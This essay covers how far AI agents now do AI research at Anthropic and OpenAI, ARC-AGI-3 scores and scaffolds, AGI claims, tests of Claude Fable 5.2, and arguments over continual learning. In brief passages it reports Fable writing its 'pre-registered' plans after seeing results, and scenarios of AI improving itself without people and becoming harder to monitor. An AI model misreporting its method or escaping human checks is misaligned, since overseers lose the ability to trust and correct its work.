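Public tests can show whether models have some of the necessary skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which, like Nadgir and colleagues' tests, requires agents to reproduce the results of published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't require choosing a good question. Anthropic acknowledges that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

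On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of this kind. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

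By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the 26% figure on 17 October.

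Anthropic made the measurement itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company believes that other developers could apply the method to their own data and have a third party validate the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk of error.

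The scale can also make steady progress look sudden. If a model gets slightly better at finishing tasks, many of them may move from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time, so a rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how fast or how well it is done. If a researcher spends two hours supervising an agent on a task that used to take two hours, Claude may have led the task without saving any time.

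### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

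In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. This is roughly equal to one agent running around the clock for every researcher. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' working time. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, because an agent can spend it repeating a failed approach or waiting for a program to finish. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

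OpenAI also tried to measure whether the agents succeeded by using an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the few days mentioned in OpenAI's definition of an intern, so the definition appears to allow for a lot of human help.

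The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it may make the agents look more useful than they are. It is easy to tell whether an agent has fixed a broken program and much harder to tell whether it has had a promising research idea. If agents do worse on tasks that are hard to judge, excluding those tasks raises the success rate.

Use of the agents grew in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of the text they produced. According to OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

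The agents can be expensive to run. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but research that takes little human effort may still take a lot of computing power.

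### Whether the work speeds itself up

For AI research to accelerate itself, better models have to shorten the time needed to develop the next ones. Giving agents more of the work is not enough if the remaining work takes as long as before. A formula known as Amdahl's law describes this limit. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

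1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This probably understates the effect, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. If it made 90% of the work twice as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8. Making that share ten times as fast would raise the overall speed-up to about 5.3, and even infinite speed on it could not raise the total above ten. Anthropic's index gives no values for s, so it cannot show which of these cases is closest. The formula also assumes that each task's share of research time equals its share of the index, which may not be true.

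The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic could have models review more of it, but this would remove a human check on the models' mistakes. If the model writing the code and the model reviewing it both miss the same kind of error, restarting a faulty training run may take more time than the automated review saved.

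Computing power is another possible bottleneck. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. They were also using coding agents more, but the company's available computing power had grown significantly too, so the agents alone don't explain the increase. A natural experiment later that month suggests that researchers had more work than the processors could handle. After new security rules restricted Astra, the processor capacity assigned to models of its class fell by a further 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If experiments are already waiting for processors, agents that design them faster will mostly add to the backlog, unless they also choose better experiments or reduce the computing power each one needs.

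The companies' figures are good evidence that agents now do a large and growing amount of the work in AI research, since both companies report a steep rise within a few months despite using different methods. The figures do not establish that acceleration is self-sustaining, and neither company measured how much sooner a model arrived because of the agents' work. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. Business Today notes that Anthropic does not claim to have reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently help create increasingly capable successors.

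Anthropic leaves the outcome open, and The Decoder describes three of its scenarios. In the first, progress levels off or is held back by shortages of energy and chips. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but that reason is weaker than it may seem, since the early rounds of self-improvement can look much the same whether or not progress will eventually level off. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people continue to direct it, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic places itself on this path. In the third, AI systems take over the whole process and improve themselves without people.

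OpenAI does not treat the third scenario as a goal to reach as quickly as possible. It acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist published a warning about these dangers at the same time, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Companies might therefore pause a loop that could run without people, because they need time to check what it produces.

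## GPT-6 Astra and the AGI claims of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before it announced its research intern. ARC Prize had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which no frontier model had reached 1% in March 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. Within days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, which made the processors used to train the model, said that AGI was here.

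### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The test has 135 games, each played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, but the first level of each is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine that idea with new ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

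For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI takes, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = (h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 100 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move without penalty, but trying moves at random greatly lowers its score. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels are weighted more heavily.

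Systems can get the same score in very different ways. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, and so would one that matched the baseline on levels worth 63% of the total and failed the rest. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

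ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and uses 55 hidden ones to officially score commercial models. When it released the test, the four frontier models on its leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

### Scaffolds made for the games

Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds while looking at only three of the 25 public games, then tested the scaffolds on all 25. One from Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. This scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Opus 4.6 could evidently read TR87's grids and use its controls well enough to play, so something else had held it back on that game.

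ARC Prize concluded that hand-made scaffolds work on games their designers have seen and do not carry over to others. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise attributes the 97.1% to a known game and the 0% to an unfamiliar one. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper lists as the researchers' targets. The scores may instead show that the scaffold carried over to one new game but not another, and either way its success on one game did not reliably predict success on the next.

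ARC Prize therefore keeps such scaffolds off its official leaderboard. It lists them on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores, most of which are unverified.

More general scaffolds soon did well on the public games. In July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tested GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. The model's official score was 0.2%, but as a coding agent it averaged between 30.6% and 39.2%, depending on the instructions. Some versions had to write their understanding of the game as a runnable program, while another could keep it as text. Across two models and two reasoning settings, requiring a program changed the score by between −7.7 and +4.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from what all the versions shared, not from a particular method of playing.

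In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a Python session that stayed open throughout the task, along with saved histories, memories and skills. They report that this scaffold raised the score from 30% to 95.5%. They also used it for programming and other long tasks, so it was not built only for these games. *Memento 3* (2026) reports a perfect score of 100 on all 25 public games for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%. In that system, the model writes a rulebook in plain language and a program that simulates the game, then checks the program against moves it has already made.

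There is reason for some caution about these scores, because anyone can study the public games. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists results like Prime Agent's separately from those on hidden competition games, partly because the public-game results lack standardised verification.

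### Two memory settings

OpenAI tried a simpler change in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. When OpenAI examined some of the attempts, it found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The scaffold kept the past moves and the brief notes the model had written with them, but once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest part.

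Suppose the model works out on its twelfth move that a yellow block opens a door. Unless it wrote this down, it has to work it out again on the thirteenth. Much later, the record that it touched the block also disappears.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

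The 38.3% is not directly comparable with the official 7.8% because the games were different. On the same public games, the model scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, so the settings roughly tripled its score. That gain may be smaller than it sounds, because the formula is squared and a model that completes the same levels as before can triple its score by using about 42% fewer actions. OpenAI ran this experiment and had an obvious interest in a higher number.

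François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted the settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 from scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

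He judges a scaffold by where it comes from, regardless of how much it helps. He would allow a general setting that adds 60 points but forbid a hint about one game that adds two. That makes sense for a test of generality, since a general setting should also help with other tasks. Prime Agent is harder to classify because it is a general tool but not a standard setting offered by a model's provider.

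### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize had two official scaffolds by the time it tested Astra. The standard one is the same for every company and keeps only the model's own notes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the company's memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both scaffolds on the hidden games at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

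| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

In the standard scaffold, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". A likely explanation is that a model that remembers its earlier thoughts has to work out the game only once, instead of using a lot of reasoning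 to reconstruct it before each move.

The gap may show how much general memory handling adds. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for these games, yet it raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. Astra must already have been able to work out most of the games, so the improvement looks like elicitation. But GPT-5.6 Sol had both of the same features in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, so a large part of Astra's score must come from the model. The exact share is unclear because the two models played different games, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. It described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its paper, but as harder in its current testing policy.

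The Next Web concludes instead that the 99.9% no longer describes the model alone, since the same weights scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold. Many news reports, including The Next Web's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from its scaffold. In the standard scaffold, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, with Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in between, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

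The second reading is right about comparisons between models, but no scaffold tests "the model alone". The standard scaffold also determines what Astra remembers. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so taking it away tests Astra in conditions it was not trained for. People don't have to write down every insight before their next move. But Astra was free to take better notes, and a system that learned as well as a person might have realised that it needed to.

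The higher score is more informative for judging how much extra work a finished model needs. The added scaffold consisted of features that OpenAI already sold, and at maximum effort it lowered the cost from about $475 to $315 per game. That is still expensive for a game that successful human players finish in a median of eight minutes.

### The training behind the score

Astra's result shows what memory adds to a heavily trained agent, not how much work a base model would need. On its launch page, OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Setting the reasoning effort to "none" does not undo this training, because its effects remain in the weights. ARC Prize's paper also reports that the newest base models, run without extra reasoning, still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a much easier test.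 The last addition to Astra may have taken little effort only because OpenAI had already done the large-scale training.

Some of that training may have targeted puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, by accident or by design, with its two earlier tests. It noticed that one of Google's Gemini 3 models used the tests' colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt didn't explain the code. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times.

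The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% under official conditions. Three months after GPT-5.5, its successor scored 7.8%, and the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extrapolated that models would master the test by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 5 reached 30.2%, which ARC Prize credited to its stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games.

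One independent test fits that suspicion. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

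There is no comparable evidence about Astra, but OpenAI had the same opportunity. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, so memorisation can't explain Astra's score. Practice with thousands of similar games might explain part of it. If so, the model would still have learned a broad skill, but the score would be weaker evidence of how it handles a kind of task its developers did not anticipate.

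### The claims and the replies

TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman welcoming people to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch. In an interview, Brockman said people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more processors.

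AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI. Huang had already announced AGI in March. TechSpot (2026) reports that his evidence at that time was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which is different from a high score on unfamiliar games. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether Astra met a standard that earlier systems had missed or Huang was applying a new one.

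ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, but it did not call Astra AGI. It reported that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described this as effectively matching people on the benchmark. But the benchmark covers only short, turn-based puzzles with a few controls, not the full range of skills in the definition.

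Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang's company sells the processors he was promoting, which is a good reason to discount his opinion but doesn't show that he was wrong.

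Marcus's own standard is a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They would count success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. Forrester, a market research firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. This is a fair criticism, since few people could do eight tasks that would each challenge an expert. Forrester also points out that Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop another definition, based on a well-educated adult. But a list written before the claim at least lets both sides check the result, which Huang's announcement did not.

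The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, rather than choosing one definition. These tests included Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Society found evidence for several aspects of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra on others. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

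The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have found it, though it may be strong evidence of OpenAI's progress.

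OpenAI's Charter instead requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) observes that Astra's puzzle scores do not show whether it meets this requirement, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. The best available evidence suggests that it does not. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and the leading model two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, reached only 53.9%.

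### Tests of Claude Fable 5.2

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on the company's general index of model performance. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the model was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because its abilities were still very uneven. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he acknowledged, most actual jobs.

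Some of his tests needed only one prompt. He asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this, but the model read the code of two apps that controlled the device and wrote six working games.

Larger projects exposed more problems. Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a first issue. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped before the launch, partly because some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, so the test showed only that Fable can plan a business.

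Mollick also had Fable do original economic research. It estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick judged the work to be better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students and close to a real contribution, but it was not publishable. The paper was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods in advance, but it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

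These are one expert's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and he had not fully checked the research. But they suggest that someone still has to recognise what is wrong with the model's work. When Fable rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, its first version was accurate but dull. Mollick told it so, and after more feedback it produced a site that he thought would have taken people months. Each correction took the model only minutes, but it had not found the problems itself. The additions were small, since a sentence of feedback was often enough, but the judgement behind them is hard to automate. In the research project, adding more agents as critics did not solve this, and their criticism made the paper longer and harder to read.

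Mollick's definition also excludes robotics, where Fable improved sharply. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for the previous Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. On AutomationBench, a set of ordinary office tasks, Fable scored 51.4%, slightly below Gemini 4 Carbon. The best models of November 2026 therefore still failed nearly half of these tasks, though they could learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

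## The objection that language models cannot learn on the job

After GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, its weights are the same as before. It can use what it found only while the record of that session, or a summary of it, is still part of the text it receives. Several prominent researchers think this kind of limit will keep language models from becoming AGI with modest additions. Their argument has three premises:

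1. General intelligence includes acquiring new skills from limited experience and keeping them.
2. Once deployed, a language model acquires skills only within its context, the text it is currently processing, and loses them when that text is gone.
3. No prompt or small finetune changes this.

If all three are true, developers need a different way for models to learn, and nobody knows how much work that would take.

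Whether AGI must be able to learn on the job depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize's definition is almost entirely about the ability to learn, while lasting memory counts for only a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Under OpenAI's definition, a system would need to learn only as much as jobs require, which may still be a lot.

### Three ways to learn chess

Suppose a language model knows the rules of chess but has never seen a game. It could learn in context, by playing with the record of its earlier games in its context window. It might notice that an opponent always attacks on the same side and prepare for that. But if a game takes about 320 tokens (80 moves at four tokens each), a thousand games take 320,000 tokens, or several hundred pages. That is roughly as much as current context windows can hold, according to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* The essay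 compares the loss of everything learned in a conversation to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

The model could also write notes, as agents have done since AutoGPT, and a scaffold could add them to the next session's context. A note such as "don't bring the queen out early" takes up little space. But strong chess players recognise thousands of patterns that they could never fully put into words, and the model would have to reread and apply its notes at every move.

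Training a model on chess games updates its weights to make good moves more probable. The model eventually favours these moves even in new positions and with nothing in its context. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way, but it needed millions of games against itself.

A language model that can program could write a chess engine, save the file and use it to beat any person, without having learned to play chess itself. Notes can therefore store a skill as well as facts, if someone can express that skill as a program. Negotiating a contract or managing people is much harder to express as a program.

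### Experience that nobody can replay

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, brought the objection to a wide audience in June 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called language models' lack of continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment) a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. He has since become more optimistic. In June 2026 he called continual learning the next big breakthrough, and StationLM lists an August episode titled "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning". But he still thinks current training does not provide it.

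Patel's reasons concern sample efficiency, which is how much a system improves from each example. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates that models are a millionth as sample efficient as people during training. Developers compensate by having models make enormous numbers of attempts, so tasks must be "grindable", meaning models can repeat them many times, as well as easy to check. For example, a thousand agents can each receive an identical copy of a software project and try to add the same feature, but they can't all practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

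Developers can build copies of shopping websites, but not of an election, a court case or a new business, where the result may take years to arrive and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. People become good at such work by learning from a few messy experiences, so Patel argues that an AI would have to do the same.

Patel also sets out the case against his view. Developers pay for training once and then use the model in billions of sessions, so poor sample efficiency in training may not matter if the model learns quickly within a session, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Training on enough different tasks might also make this ability general. At $10 per million tokens, $3 billion would buy 300 trillion tokens, enough for 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each at almost a billion tasks. Creating that many useful tasks would probably be harder than paying for the attempts.

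Longer contexts might make weight updates unnecessary. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the cost, and Patel asks what would happen if those six months fitted into a model's context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and good memory systems can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

The evidence for this is mixed so far. Astra did much better in ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, but people can finish those games in minutes, and memory works less well over longer periods. In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* said that continual learning still consisted entirely of scaffolds that insert text files into an agent's context, often clumsily. Its example is Claude ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

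Patel doubts that a growing context can ever be enough for a model to learn on the job. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it elsewhere. He compares a context that stores everything to a savant's recall of random tables of numbers. He also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that a model can get worse when it handles longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

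### Putting experience into the weights

An alternative is to keep training the model after its release, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so changing them to learn something new can destroy older knowledge. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is still a problem in large language models. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

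SEAL's results suggest that a finetune may store little new information. After finetuning on 200 passages at once, its model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about them. The test was easier than a job in one respect, because an employee has to learn things one after another and remember the earlier ones.

Three AI researchers discussed this harder case in September 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described how the software company Cursor updates its Composer model. According to 张's Chinese summary of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Cursor tests the latest version on an internal benchmark every five hours and releases it only if it has improved.

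This works less well when a company wants to keep making small updates for a single customer or task. O'Neill said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of such updates if the company finetunes them on examples or uses on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. A model updated every five hours would reach 300 updates in about two months, so it might start forgetting well before the six months that a new employee may need to become productive.

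Millidge said that a base model can't absorb new training indefinitely, so developers eventually have to train a new one. The three expected new models to come faster, going from one every three months to one every week, then every day and finally every hour, at which point continual learning would be solved in practice.

That could work for skills that many users need, because a developer could replace a model that fails at something in March with one that succeeds in June. It is less convincing for knowledge that exists only inside one company, which may not want its records in a model that its competitors use. Separate updates for each customer would avoid this, but an update that stored a company's records would have to be far larger than Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe their plan to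 train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. They claim that memory is a bigger bottleneck than raw intelligence, though they have a commercial interest in saying so.

Researchers at the large companies have sounded confident about continual learning. In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas later predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That prediction is hard to reconcile with Pathways AI's description of agents in August 2025. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that current models already have vast knowledge in their weights and large contexts, and lack only a way to move information from one to the other. If that is all they lack, the objection could be correct about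 today's models and AGI could still be close.

### Doubts about the current way of learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is more fundamental than memory. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and many people cite it in support of scaling up language models. But Sutton now thinks that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its model of the world. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

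Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure builds on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. Oak Lab is aiming for a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain, so the idea still needs much more development. If it works, developers might be able to apply it to language models too, which would undermine the third premise even if Sutton is right that training on human text is a poor place to start.

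Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute who wrote *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* in 2020, expects AGI to come from a different kind of system than language models. In an early 2026 interview, Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he said he works on "brain-like" AGI, which someone might build by reverse-engineering or reinventing the way human brains start companies and create science and technology from scratch. He called coding agents an important development, but said he expected and feared that the reinforcement learning branch of AI would become more important.

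"From scratch" is a demanding standard. A language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing, so its discoveries don't show that it could have built up science unaided. But no individual scientist starts from nothing either. Byrnes's comparison is more persuasive for humanity as a whole, which created mathematics and engineering without a teacher over thousands of years.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, did much to show the benefits of scale with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. He has since agreed with Patel about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", this time with much larger computers. The article argues in response that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about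 to stop working.

The participants in the September discussion were also unsure whether the current approach will be enough. Patel asked what technical reason would best explain the absence of superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that models would have failed to generalise beyond their training environments and continual learning would still be unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. Schulman agreed with his explanation and added that each new model impresses people until they have used it for about a month and found its weaknesses. O'Neill wondered how far the current combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If progress requires a fundamentally new technique, today's models may be unable to invent it.

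### World models and driving

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language is the wrong material to learn from. In April 2024, Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* quoted him calling language models "a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence. He said they lacked reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. By June 2026 he had softened his wording. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". He still thought that going beyond current systems would require new paradigms.

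LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models, which predict the results of actions so that an agent can choose between them. His design compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, instead of predicting every word or pixel. For example, it can predict that a glass pushed off a table will fall without predicting each reflection on the glass. A robot using V-JEPA 2, an early model of this type from Meta, could move objects it had not seen before. Gao's paperclip agent also relied on a world model, but he expected one to emerge from predicting text. Claude Fable 5.2's rapid improvement in simulated robotics suggests that systems built on language models can also make progress on physical tasks.

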